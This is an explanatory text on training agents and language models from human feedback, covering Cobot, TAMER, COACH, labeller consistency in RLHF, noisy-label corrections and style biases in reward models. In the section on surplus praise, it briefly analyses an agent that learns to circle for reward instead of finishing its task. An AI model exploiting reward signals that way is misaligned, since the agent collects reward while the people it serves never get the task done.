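*Cobot*, by Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, describes a software agent that learned from users' rewards in LambdaMOO, a text-based online world where users talk and act by typing. Every few minutes the agent, also called Cobot, chose one of nine actions, such as raising a topic, commenting on the mood of the room, introducing two users or staying silent. Two of the nine started a "roll call", a word game in which users sign up to a phrase they agree with.

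Users could type "reward" or "punish" at any time, and existing commands such as "hug" and "spank" counted as weaker versions of these. The software attributed all feedback to Cobot's latest chosen action. But Cobot also replied when users addressed it, and some users probably meant to reward or punish those replies.

In five months Cobot took 63,123 actions and received 3,171 pieces of feedback, about one for every 20 actions. Of the 254 users who gave any, 218 gave 20 or fewer. User M alone gave 594, nearly a fifth of the total. To keep such users from dominating, Isbell and colleagues learned a separate policy (a rule that sets the probability of each action) for each user and mixed the policies of whoever was in the room.

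Twenty pieces of feedback are only about two per action, so most users' policies stayed close to random choice. However, User M's policy chose roll calls 99% of the time, compared with 22% at random. User S's feedback, only 69 pieces, raised the share of comments on the room from 11% to 38%. Cobot's behaviour shifted towards each user's preferences when that user was present, which confirms that it learned from the rewards but not that users enjoyed its company more.

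Meanwhile, the average reward per action fell. *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2000), the researchers' longer account, shows that rewards and punishments together also became rarer, even from Users M and S. Users may have become bored, since people on LambdaMOO valued novelty, or they may have been satisfied and seen no need to keep giving feedback. Suppose a user who likes only roll calls rewards half of them at first and a tenth of them later. If roll calls rise from 22% to 99% of Cobot's actions, the average reward still falls from 0.11 to 0.10, and a developer watching that number would conclude that training had failed.

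### Rewards for actions the robot has not taken yet

Feedback was more frequent in a laboratory game described in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, 2006), in which 18 people were asked to teach Sophie, a simulated robot, to bake a cake. Participants gave feedback on a scale from -1 to 1 by dragging the mouse up for positive and down for negative. Sophie learned through Q-learning, which estimates an action's value as its immediate reward plus the discounted rewards that follow. All but one participant succeeded in teaching Sophie to bake the cake.

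Participants gave an average of 0.77 rewards per action, and the rate rose over the first three quarters of training. Some said they gave more once they realised Sophie was learning from them. Unlike Cobot's users, the participants also had a clear goal, a short session and a payment that depended on the result.

On average, 69.8% of the rewards were positive. Most participants already favoured praise in the first quarter of training, before the robot, Sophie, behaved correctly, so its progress does not explain the imbalance. Several believed that the robot would learn better from encouragement. Others may have given up on punishment because a Q-learning agent shows no immediate reaction to it.

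Participants could also attach a reward to an object by clicking on it. The instructions described all messages as feedback, but 15 of the 18 participants rewarded the empty bowl or tray while it was still on the shelf. Thomaz and colleagues interpret these rewards as hints about what to use next, because no correct sequence involved leaving the bowl or tray empty on the shelf. Sophie's algorithm treated them as praise for what had just happened, so if Sophie had put down the eggs and a participant then rewarded the bowl, it would have learned to put down the eggs.

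Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) gave guidance its own channel in a companion paper with the same main title. A guidance message about an object limited Sophie's next choice to actions involving that object, while trainers still used the reward channel to evaluate past actions. In a second user study, adding the guidance channel significantly improved several measures of learning.

One reason may be that guidance leaves fewer actions to explore. Sophie had up to seven actions to choose from. If only one is right, a random choice finds it one time in seven, or one time in two if guidance narrows the options to two. For four such choices in a row, the chance of success rises from 1 in 2,401 to 1 in 16. Guidance messages also no longer enter the reward signal as false praise. Researchers later added a button for encouragement, which made people less likely to use rewards to encourage the agent.

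### Predicting what the trainer would say

Knox and Stone's TAMER, short for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement, handles human reward differently from Q-learning. It works in three steps:

1. Learn a model, H, that predicts the feedback a person would give for each action in each situation.
2. Divide each new piece of feedback among the recent actions that could have caused it, and adjust H to fit.
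3. Choose the action with the highest predicted feedback, without adding any rewards expected later.

The second step allows for reaction time. Suppose that people take between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds to respond, with every delay equally likely, and that each action lasts 0.3 seconds. If a person presses the button just as an action ends, that action has a one-in-six chance of being the cause. The action before it has a chance of one in two, and the one before that has a chance of one in three. TAMER uses these chances as weights, c, and adjusts H to reduce the difference between the actual feedback and

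Σ c_i × H(situation i, action i)

Crediting only the latest action would be wrong five times out of six in this example. Cobot's designers could ignore the problem because their agent acted only every few minutes.

### How surplus praise can teach an agent to circle

TAMER's third step protects it from a problem that generous trainers can cause. Suppose an agent is one step from its goal. The trainer gives +1 for each step towards the goal, including the last, and -0.5 for each step away. The agent can finish and earn 1, or step away and back, which earns 0.5 each time and leaves it where it started.

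A learner that adds up future rewards multiplies a reward k steps ahead by γ^k, where γ is a discount between 0 and 1. Circling forever is then worth V = -0.5 + γ + γ²V, because the next lap starts two steps later. Solving for V gives

V = (γ - 0.5)/(1 - γ²)

| Discount, γ | Value of finishing | Value of circling forever |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 2.11 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 24.6 |

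If the discount factor is above about 0.82, the agent gets more reward by never finishing. Sophie's discount factor was 0.75, low enough to avoid this problem in this example. The problem arises only because the trainer gives more praise than criticism on each lap. If the trainer gave -1 for a step away, each lap would have a negative value and the agent would always finish.

TAMER compares only the predicted feedback for the next action, which is +1 for finishing and -0.5 for stepping away, so it finishes. Its designers assume that the trainer has already considered an action's consequences when judging it. TAMER therefore needs feedback along the way. If a trainer rewards only the final step, the agent has no basis for choosing the steps that lead to it. White, Wu and colleagues (2024) also note in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* that choosing actions this way may not produce the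 best behaviour in continuous control, where an agent makes fine adjustments to its movements.

### When praise fades as the agent improves

TAMER assumes that the same action in the same situation deserves the same feedback throughout training. MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) found that this assumption is false. Whether people gave positive or negative feedback for a decision depended on what the learner usually did at the time. Their method, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), interprets feedback as an estimate of the advantage:

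A(s, a) = Q(s, a) - V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the long-term value of action a in situation s, and V(s) is the average value of what the agent currently does there. The advantage is positive for an action that is better than usual and negative for one that is worse.

Suppose a robot can stand still, walk or run towards a goal, and that these actions have values of 0, 0.6 and 1.

| What the robot usually does | Feedback for standing still | Feedback for walking | Feedback for running |
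|---|---|---|---|
| Stands still | 0 | +0.6 | +1 |
| Walks | -0.6 | 0 | +0.4 |
| Runs | -1 | -0.4 | 0 |

If the robot discovers walking first, the trainer gives it +0.6. By the time it tries running, the trainer is used to seeing it walk and gives only +0.4. A model that treats feedback as a fixed reward therefore rates walking above running. The trainer could correct this by giving zeros for walking, but Cobot's satisfied users tended to give no feedback. Even if the software counted silence as zero, the praise for running would also fade to zero once the robot usually ran.

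COACH does not store feedback as the value of an action. It uses each piece of feedback immediately to change the policy:

change in policy = step size × feedback × gradient of log P(action)

The gradient is the direction of change that makes the action more likely. The +0.4 for running therefore makes running more likely, even though walking once earned more. When the robot always runs, the feedback is near zero and the policy stops changing. If it starts walking again, the -0.4 it receives moves the policy back towards running.

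COACH also tolerates one form of positive bias, in which a trainer adds the same bonus to every piece of feedback. The bonus has zero average effect on the policy because the action probabilities must still add up to 1. In a short session, though, it can by chance strengthen actions the agent already favours, which may explain the gains from constant rewards in machine translation. A bonus given only to some actions still biases the policy.

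### Two buttons or eleven numbers

A trainer with only "good" and "bad" buttons cannot easily express that running is better than walking. A finer scale makes this easier, but trainers may use it less consistently. Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023) tested this trade-off in *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”* with 90 crowdworkers, who watched three-second clips of a robot arm trying to press a button. Half rated each clip "good" or "bad" and half rated it from 0 to 10. After 100 clips, the same 100 played again unannounced.

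The table compares participants' agreement with their own earlier answers with the agreement expected from random answers spread evenly over the scale.

| Scale | Agreement | Expected from random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Good or bad | 76.3% | 50% |
| 0 to 10, exact match | 25.2% | 9% |
| 0 to 10, within one point | 58.2% | 26% |
| 0 to 10, within two points | 77.7% | 40% |

When numerical answers within two points of each other counted as consistent, they were about as consistent as the binary ones. The comparison with random answers suggests that the more lenient test doesn't fully explain this. Total study time was about 30 minutes for each group.

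Between the two showings, 74 of the 90 participants changed their average feedback by more than half a point on the scale from 0 to 10, and 48 of them became more positive. The clips were identical, so the change cannot have come from the robot improving. COACH allows for feedback that changes with the agent's behaviour, but people's standards can also drift while the behaviour stays the same.

Ratings from 0 to 10 create another problem for TAMER because none is negative. Yu and colleagues subtracted 5 before training, but people differ in which number they consider neutral. If a generous trainer gives bad actions a 6, TAMER receives +1. TAMER initially predicts 0 for an untried action, so the agent may repeat the bad action instead of exploring.

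Their fix, STEADY, estimates where each person's dividing line between high and low scores lies. It splits a person's first 20 scores at their average, then adds each new score to whichever group, high or low, would leave the two groups further apart. Clear scores get more weight than borderline ones. Yu and colleagues trained a TAMER agent on each participant's feedback and tested it on the real robot, where the total reward could range from -50 to 14. Agents trained on numeric scores with STEADY scored on average 4.22 points higher than those trained on binary feedback and 5.12 points higher than those trained on numeric scores with 5 subtracted. So the finer scale helped only after the software adjusted for how each person used it. However, the participants rated recorded clips, so they could not adapt to the agent they were training.

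### Rating short clips

White and colleagues had people give feedback while an agent learned. Participants watched one- to two-second clips and rated each as good or bad. A reward model learned from these ratings, and the agent trained on the model's predictions.

Their method also adjusts for generous and severe raters. It ranks the clips by predicted reward and sets the boundaries between ratings so that each category contains as many clips as the rater put there. If someone rates 30 of 100 clips good, the boundary falls just below the 30 highest predictions. Someone who rates 60 clips good gets a lower boundary, so a "good" from that person is weaker evidence of a high reward.

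Twenty people spent 30 minutes rating clips and 30 minutes comparing pairs of clips, in random order. They made 14.03 ratings or 8.7 comparisons a minute. Because each comparison covers two clips, they judged more clips per minute when comparing (17.4). Seven people gave feedback for each of two simulated bodies learning to move forwards, and ratings trained the agent about as well as comparisons or better. Participants also found rating less demanding.

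One of the researchers then tried scales with two to eight categories and got better results with three to seven than with two or eight. This is weak evidence for any particular number, because each scale was tested with only one rater and three runs. White and colleagues also warn that some categories can end up with far more clips than others. If an agent improves until nearly every clip is good, further ratings provide little information about which behaviour is best. COACH's trainers, by contrast, would praise the agent less as it improved, but their criticism of its mistakes would remain informative.

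### A robot in a shopping mall

Designers can also reward something an observer can see instead of asking the user. Song, Okafuji and colleagues (2026), in *What you reward is what you learn*, compared both approaches over 12 days in a Japanese shopping mall, where a 28 cm robot gave directions and chatted with visitors. The robot had six settings, which combined slow, normal or fast speech with concise or detailed answers.

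The researchers trained it separately on three rewards, each either 1 or 0:

- The visitor rated the conversation 6 or 7 out of 7.
- The conversation ended with thanks or a farewell.
- The visitor took at least two turns.

Because visitors in earlier studies had rated the robot generously, the researchers did not count a 5 as a success. Three of them watched live video and decided the other two rewards by majority vote. These third-party judgments recorded whether something happened, not how good the conversation was.

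The learning method, Thompson sampling, keeps a range of plausible success rates for each setting. Before each conversation, it draws one value at random from each range and uses the setting with the highest draw. Settings that succeed get used more, but rarely tried ones still get used occasionally because their ranges are wide. The robot had 467 to 480 conversations under each reward, and the table shows how often it used each setting.

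| Setting | Trained on visitor ratings | Trained on closings | Trained on two turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, concise | 9% | 20% | 42% |
| Slow, detailed | 8% | 2% | 2% |
| Normal, concise | 20% | 31% | 21% |
| Normal, detailed | 50% | 22% | 4% |
| Fast, concise | 3% | 24% | 6% |
| Fast, detailed | 9% | 2% | 25% |

Song and colleagues conclude that the choice of reward determines which way of speaking the robot learns. But each reward had only one training run, with different visitors, so some preferences may be due to chance. When the robot trained on closings, for example, four settings had similar success rates, from 33% to 39%.

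The researchers also ran 450 conversations with settings chosen at random and scored them by all three rewards.

| Setting | High visitor rating | Closing | Two turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, concise | 42% | 27% | 41% |
| Slow, detailed | 40% | 29% | 51% |
| Normal, concise | 63% | 24% | 47% |
| Normal, detailed | 57% | 43% | 64% |
| Fast, concise | 74% | 50% | 67% |
| Fast, detailed | 72% | 47% | 76% |

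Here the two fast settings scored highest on every reward, although the robot trained on visitor ratings had used the fast, concise one in only 3% of conversations. Song and colleagues caution that the visitors differed, because this run took place mainly on holidays and the training mostly on weekdays. In the training run for closings, none of the eight fast, detailed conversations ended with a closing. If the true rate had been 47%, the chance of seeing no closings would have been about 0.6%, so the difference in visitors probably affected the results.

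The random run still provides evidence that the rewards measure different things. Visitors rated normal, concise speech about as highly as normal, detailed speech, but the concise speech led to a closing in only 24% of conversations, compared with 43% for the detailed speech. This comparison is more convincing than the one between the trained robots because all three rewards scored the same conversations.

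## How consistent the comparisons behind RLHF are

The labellers who compare chatbot answers for RLHF receive detailed written instructions, unlike people who rate products in passing. Ouyang and colleagues chose labellers with a screening test and answered the labellers' questions in a shared chat room. Labellers judge every pair they are shown, so ratings aren't missing as they are in the LaunchCast and eBay data. However, many labelling screens force a choice. Lambert points out that a scale with an even number of grades rules out ties. Labellers then have to pick a winner even if they see no difference or have no opinion.

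### How often labellers agree

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time when picking the best of four short texts, compared with 25% for random guessing. Hired labellers agreed with the researchers on 38% of choices about sentiment and 46% of choices about summaries.

Later projects mostly compared two answers at a time, so labellers guessing at random would agree 50% of the time. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), labellers agreed with each other on 72% of the training comparisons. Researchers agreed on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% of those they had discussed. Ouyang and colleagues reported 72.6% agreement among the labellers who produced their training data and 77.3% among a separate group who had not taken the screening test.

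In a simple model, each labeller independently picks the better answer with probability p, so two labellers agree with probability p² + (1 - p)². An agreement rate of 72% then implies that p is 0.83. If a researcher is as accurate as a labeller, the majority verdict of three labellers should match the researcher's choice 78% of the time. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* found 77%, up from 72% for one labeller, so much of the disagreement seems to average out like random error. Even a perfect verdict would match the researcher only 83% of the time, because the researcher also makes mistakes.

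In recent papers, how often annotators agree depends heavily on the task. In *RMB* (2024), annotators agreed on 70% of helpfulness comparisons and 86% of harmlessness comparisons. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people judging which of two arguments was more persuasive agreed only 56% of the time. For conversations about dementia care, *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52 overall and 0.78 for an easier set of comparisons.

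Forcing people to pick a winner makes their disagreement look more serious than it is. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), people comparing research ideas could declare a tie. They gave the same answer in 44% of comparisons and chose opposite winners in only 10%. In the other 46%, one person declared a tie and the other picked a winner. If everyone who declared a tie had been forced to guess, half of that 46% would have become agreements and half contradictions, so agreement would have been at most 67%.

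High agreement does not guarantee valid judgments. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) found that three language models used as judges agreed with each other about 80% of the time and with people about 70% of the time. Part of the agreement between models may come from a shared bias, because all three favoured whichever answer came second. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the second answer over 60% of the time.

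### Answers without a preference behind them

Two labellers can disagree because they want different things, or because neither has a settled view. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish four kinds of response:

- A non-attitude comes from someone who has no preference and answers because the task requires it.
- A constructed preference is one that a person forms on the spot, from whatever the question brings to mind.
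- A measurement artifact comes from a confusing task or careless reading.
- A genuine preference stays much the same over time and when the wording changes.

One recommendation is to train on genuine preferences, give non-attitudes little or no weight, and interpret constructed preferences with caution. A developer can tell these apart only by asking the same person equivalent questions more than once. Repetition can't reveal every problem, because a labeller who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will answer consistently even if the developer meant something else.

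Few preference datasets contain repeated questions. Ghafouri and colleagues found some in PRISM, in which people chatted with language models and rated up to four answers to their opening prompt on a scale from 1 to 100. In 683 cases the same person had rated nearly identical material twice, and in 136 of them (20%) the ratings differed by at least 15 points. The researchers classified the 44 cases in which the prompt, the answer and the model were identical.

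| Kind of response | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A standard greeting received 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model received 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | An answer that only repeated the user's words received 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | Agreement with a political statement received 63 and 85 |

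The researchers selected cases in which the ratings differed, so the 25 non-attitudes are 57% of these cases, not of all ratings. They also had to judge whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about each answer. Users might have a preference even about a greeting, because PRISM users often rated several answers together. Someone may have given the same greeting 10 beside a better one and 100 when it was the best available.

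The paper also reports that the typical PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56.4% of similar pairs. This figure seems to come from a much larger pool of about 44,000 pairs, matched by prompt. PRISM contains roughly 8,000 conversations with up to six pairs of opening answers each, so most of that pool probably consists of different answers to the same prompt, which raters were supposed to score differently.

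The other dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues identified three pairs of prompts they considered equivalent. Ratings within these pairs differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to maximise its power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

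The reactor prompts, though similar, received average ratings of 79.6 and 64.7, so raters as a group saw a difference between them, perhaps because one sounds more like sabotage. A pair about reverse-engineering software is stronger evidence of instability. Its average ratings were almost equal, at 48.2 and 49.3, yet 22.2% of people rated the two prompts more than 30 points apart. Only 5% did so for two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives.

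### Removing inconsistent raters

To study the consequences of inconsistency, Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the *PluriHarms* prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated a ratio for each rater:

inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within a theme / variance expected for random sets of the rater's scores

A ratio near 1 means that a rater's scores vary as much within a theme as across random prompts. Li and colleagues interpret this as a sign of weak or absent preferences, but they deliberately included prompts ranging from harmless to dangerous. Suppose someone scores five privacy prompts of increasing severity 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. The variance of these scores is 800, and if random sets of that person's scores vary as much, the ratio is 1. Someone who gives all five prompts 90 has a ratio of 0 and counts as perfectly consistent. The ratio may therefore partly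 separate people who judge the details of a request from people who judge its topic.

The more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings that averaged 13.2 points higher than those of the less consistent half. Removing the less consistent half would therefore raise the overall average by only about half that much.

Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly sampled five raters for each prompt and took the majority verdict, counting ratings above 50 as harmful. Compared with sampling from all raters, 17 verdicts changed when they sampled only from the more consistent half, and 11 changed when they sampled only from the less consistent half. The paper's headline figure is that filtering flips 18.6% of verdicts, which appears to combine both counts (28 of 150 prompts). If so, removing the less consistent half changed 11.3% of verdicts.

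The researchers do not report how many verdicts would change if a random half of the raters were removed. Some would, because Li and colleagues chose mostly borderline prompts and five is a small number of raters. Removing a random half would be a useful control, like shuffling the stars in the eBay study.

The less consistent raters were more permissive, so filtering them out also makes the remaining group stricter. Li and colleagues treated disagreement about harm as information, and found that people with more experience of online toxicity gave higher ratings, while more educated people gave lower ones. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic and psychological traits hardly predicted a rater's inconsistency, so filtering probably does not exclude one demographic group, though it could still exclude a point of view. They did not determine whether filtering produces a better reward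 model.

Repeating questions tests a labeller's consistency more directly than comparing scores within a theme. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8% of each labeller's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. In their example, this adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. With 20 repeats, a labeller's agreement rate has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, which is precise enough to identify very careless labellers but not to rank the others.

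### The same choice three days later

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026), a study of chatbot memory, included a small test of this kind. People compared pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. One answer in each pair drew on stored information about them and the other did not. They could call either answer "slightly better" or "much better", or say the two were about the same. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

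| Original choice | Same answer preferred again | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

Strong preferences appeared more stable, but the 15-percentage-point difference has a standard error of about 11 points, so it could be due to chance. Some people who did not repeat their choice may have switched to a tie rather than to the other answer.

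The researchers trained and tested their preference model on only the "much better" choices, 291 of 673. This probably removed some noise, but it also discarded over half the data and left a test set of clearer cases. The model predicted 72.8% of these choices correctly, but this result is limited evidence of how well it would predict weaker preferences.

People are more consistent in some judgments than in others. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) found that people's judgments of how similar two answers were remained highly stable after a substantial delay, even with the answers in reverse order. When people are asked which answer they prefer, they have to decide for themselves which qualities matter, and they may decide differently the next time.

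### What random flips do to the reward

If each person has a fixed preference and reports the opposite 20% of the time, two answers agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, the overall rate in the memory study. Suppose, then, that 90% of labellers truly prefer answer A to answer B, and that 20% of all labels are flipped at random. The observed share for A is

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward gap between two responses is the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer one to the other. Here it falls from log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 to log(0.74/0.26) = 1.05, so the reward model still ranks A first, but by less than half the true margin. With a KL penalty of strength 1, ideal RLHF training would multiply the odds of producing A rather than B by 2.8 instead of 9.

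The table shows the same calculation for other preference rates.

| True share preferring A | Observed share | True reward gap | Inferred reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| 0.90 | 0.74 | 2.20 | 1.05 |
| 0.99 | 0.79 | 4.60 | 1.35 |

Random flips shrink large gaps the most, so a developer can't restore the true rewards by multiplying them by the same number. This uneven shrinking can reverse a ranking if a reward model adds up advantages it learned from separate comparisons. Suppose one answer avoids a dangerous mistake, an advantage worth 4.60, while another has six minor advantages worth 0.41 each. The safe answer should win by about 2.2. After the flips it loses, because its advantage appears to be worth 1.35 and the six minor ones 1.45 in total.

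A developer who knows the flip rate, ε, can recover the true preference rate:

true rate = (observed rate - ε) / (1 - 2ε)

In the example, the corrected rate is (0.74 - 0.2)/0.6 = 0.9. The developer can estimate ε by repeating questions, but the correction magnifies chance variation. Here the developer would need about six times as many labels to estimate the rate as precisely as with labels that had no flips. The correction also assumes that changed answers are mistakes. If someone is undecided and would choose A 80% of the time, the variation is part of their preference, and the Bradley-Terry model already represents it as a moderate gap in reward.

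### Length, formatting and a confident tone

Careless labellers do not always choose at random. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's website for comparing chatbots, warns that some users may rely on length, tone or formatting instead of reading both answers carefully.

Flipping 20% of labels has the same effect as choosing at random in 40% of comparisons, because half of the random choices match the labeller's real preference. The table compares labellers who choose at random in those 40% with labellers who pick the longer answer.

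| True share preferring the shorter answer | 40% of choices random | 40% of choices go to the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| 0.6 | 0.56 | 0.36 |

The shorter answer stays ahead in every row when careless labellers choose at random. If they favour the longer answer instead, the shorter one loses even if 80% of people would prefer it after reading both.

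Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, looked for such influences in 29,347 PRISM ratings. Before chatting, participants had said how important seven qualities were to them, including factual accuracy, creativity and safety. Among answers to the same prompt, length, formatting and the language of refusals, which the survey had not asked about, were at least as closely associated with ratings as the researchers' text-based measures of the seven qualities. This is a correlation, and longer answers may also have contained more useful information. Chen and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Hosking and others in which people judged assertive answers to be more factual than they were.

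Some participants' preferences about length seem to have been matters of taste rather than mistakes. Those whose written comments asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings, and those who asked for longer answers gave it more. A reward model that learns one average preference for length will suit neither group.

To separate style from content, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used a language model to rewrite answers so that one feature became stronger while the rest stayed as similar as possible. The features included length, lists, jargon, vagueness and agreement with the user. Three people judged each of 100 rewritten pairs per feature. The choices of reward models and of language models acting as judges conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. On average, the features had a weak negative correlation with human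 choices (-0.12) and a moderate positive correlation with a strong reward model's choices (0.36).

The reward models' training data offers a partial explanation. When only one of two answers contained a list, labellers had chosen it 65.5% of the time, and they had chosen the answer with jargon in 54.4% of similar comparisons. In the experiment, the models scored the rewritten answer with a list higher 89.5% of the time. They may have learned a stronger preference than the labellers had, but some increase would be expected even if they hadn't. Under the Bradley-Terry model, 65.5% corresponds to a reward bonus of 0.64. A reward model that learned exactly this bonus would always score the list higher when two answers were otherwise equal, whereas people would still choose plain text about a third of the time.

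Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced these biases by adding training pairs in which the answer with the exaggerated feature was labelled as worse. The rate at which models disagreed with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average difference between how often models and people chose the exaggerated answer fell from 20.5 to 10 percentage points. This method works only for biases the developer has identified, and it can overcorrect if people do like the feature. Other methods change the labelling question or train the labellers.

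### Training that expects wrong labels

Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RIME*, developed a method for training simulated robots on comparisons that contain errors. Neural networks usually learn general patterns before they memorise exceptions, so a label that contradicts a partly trained reward model is more likely to be wrong. RIME sorts the labels using the probability that the reward model gives to each labeller's choice:

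1. If the choice is reasonably probable, RIME trains on the label. The cut-off changes during training and is more lenient at first, when the model's predictions are less reliable.
2. If the choice is improbable, RIME leaves the label out.
3. If the probability is below one in a thousand, RIME reverses the label and trains on the opposite choice.

Before using any labels, RIME also trains the reward model to predict a reward for exploring unfamiliar situations. Without this step, early mistakes in sorting labels could make the model less accurate, and it would then sort later labels badly.

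Cheng and colleagues tested RIME on simulated labels, with up to 30% of them flipped at random. At 30%, a robot arm trained with RIME pressed a button in 80% of attempts, compared with 22% for the method that RIME extends. But RIME needed 20,000 comparisons, and with 10,000 its success rate fell to 38.8%. In a smaller test, five students with no knowledge of robotics compared attempts at a backflip. Nearly 40% of their choices conflicted with a reward function written by experts, yet an agent trained with RIME learned to do consecutive backflips from 100 comparisons. Some of those conflicts may have been differences of taste rather than errors.

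RIME is suited to randomly flipped labels because they follow no pattern that the reward model could learn early. But if the model learns a shared preference for long answers, RIME may treat a label favouring a short, correct answer as an error and discard or reverse it. The method could therefore strengthen a bias that most labellers share, and could remove the choices of a minority whose values consistently differ. Cheng and colleagues caution that real human errors may differ from the simulated ones.

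Another approach estimates how reliable each labeller is, so that careless people count for less. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such models can fit many kinds of inconsistency, but argue that one measure of noise cannot distinguish an answer that reflects no preference from one that depends on the wording. A developer should give little weight to answers that reflect no preference, but can still learn from those that depend on the wording by keeping it fixed.

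### Keeping disagreement in the reward model

When labellers have different values, a developer may want to preserve their disagreement. A distributional reward model predicts a range of rewards for each answer instead of one number. In one version, each answer has an average reward, μ, and a spread, σ, and the chance that a labeller prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A - μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

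where Φ converts its input into a probability using the normal distribution. If A's average is higher by 1 and both spreads are 0.5, A wins 92% of comparisons. With spreads of 2, it wins only 64%. An ordinary reward model would interpret 64% as a small advantage for A, while a distributional model can learn from comparisons with other answers that A has a larger average advantage but divides opinion. The developer can then avoid answers that a substantial minority strongly dislikes.

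The spread does not show why people disagree, because random flips and answers from people with no real opinion widen it just as different values do. Only asking the same people the same questions again can separate these causes. The model also does not correct a shared bias, so if most labellers are impressed by a confident tone, the average reward of confident answers will be too high.

Learning a separate reward for each person would preserve more information, but it requires many ratings from each of them. In PRISM, people differed consistently in how much they valued response length, but the median person had only six conversations, too few to estimate individual preferences well. Chen and colleagues found that personal information improved predictions of people's choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while using a stronger model trained on everyone's ratings together improved them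 by 1.11 points.

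## Changing the labelling screen

A developer can change the screen, the question or the labellers' training to get more useful labels, as well as filter and correct the labels afterwards. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested whether such changes make people's choices fit the formula that a learning algorithm uses to interpret them.

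### Two ways to judge a clip

People who train an agent usually compare short clips of its behaviour, and the algorithm relies on an assumption about how they choose between them. The usual assumption is that people judge each clip by its partial return, the sum of the rewards the agent collects during the clip. An alternative is that they judge it by regret, which measures how far the agent's moves fell short of the best possible ones.

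Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used a game in which a van crosses a grid to a destination. Each move costs 1 point, each coin adds 1, and the move that reaches the destination earns 50. Suppose the van starts five moves away. In one clip, it spends three moves collecting two coins and ends six moves from the destination. In the other, it drives straight toward the destination for three moves and ends two moves away. No coins remain on either route to the destination.

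| Clip | Points so far | Best possible points afterwards | Best possible final score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collects coins | -1 | 45 | 44 | 2 |
| Drives straight on | -3 | 49 | 46 | 0 |

Regret is the best possible score from the start, 46, minus the best final score still possible after the clip. The coin clip is 2 points better than the other clip by partial return but 2 points worse by regret, so the two assumptions predict opposite choices from the same labeller.

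Regret resembles the advantage in COACH, except that it compares the agent's moves with the best possible behaviour instead of the agent's usual behaviour. When both clips start in the same place and run to the end of the task, and nothing is random, regret and partial return rank them the same way. The difference therefore matters little for single chatbot answers, but it could matter for long conversations and for agents that work in many steps.

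### Displayed numbers, training and new questions

All participants first learned the game and its points. The researchers therefore knew which clip each measure favoured, while the learning algorithm saw only people's choices. They tested three changes, each in one version for partial return and one for regret:

- **Displayed numbers.** The screen showed each clip's points so far or its regret, labelled "opportunity cost". Nobody told participants to use the numbers.
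- **Training.** Participants learned to calculate one of the measures and practised on other maps with feedback. The question then named the measure, for example "which path has the highest score so far?"
- **A new question.** The usual question was "Which path do you prefer?" The version for partial return asked which path had "better immediate outcomes", and the version for regret asked which reflected "better decision-making".

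The table shows how often people chose the clip that the measure favoured.

| Change | People per group | Partial return, control | Partial return, after change | Regret, control | Regret, after change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed numbers | 39 to 43 | 48.6% | 75.3% | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a different game | 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% | 72.9% | 72.6% |
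| New question | 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% | 69.9% | 68.7% |

The displayed numbers had a large effect even though participants weren't told to follow them, much as predicted ratings do on film sites. Showing them is only a proof of concept, because a developer who could calculate them would already know the reward. Developers can use training in practice, but the trained groups also answered a different question from the control group, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the training from the effect of the question.

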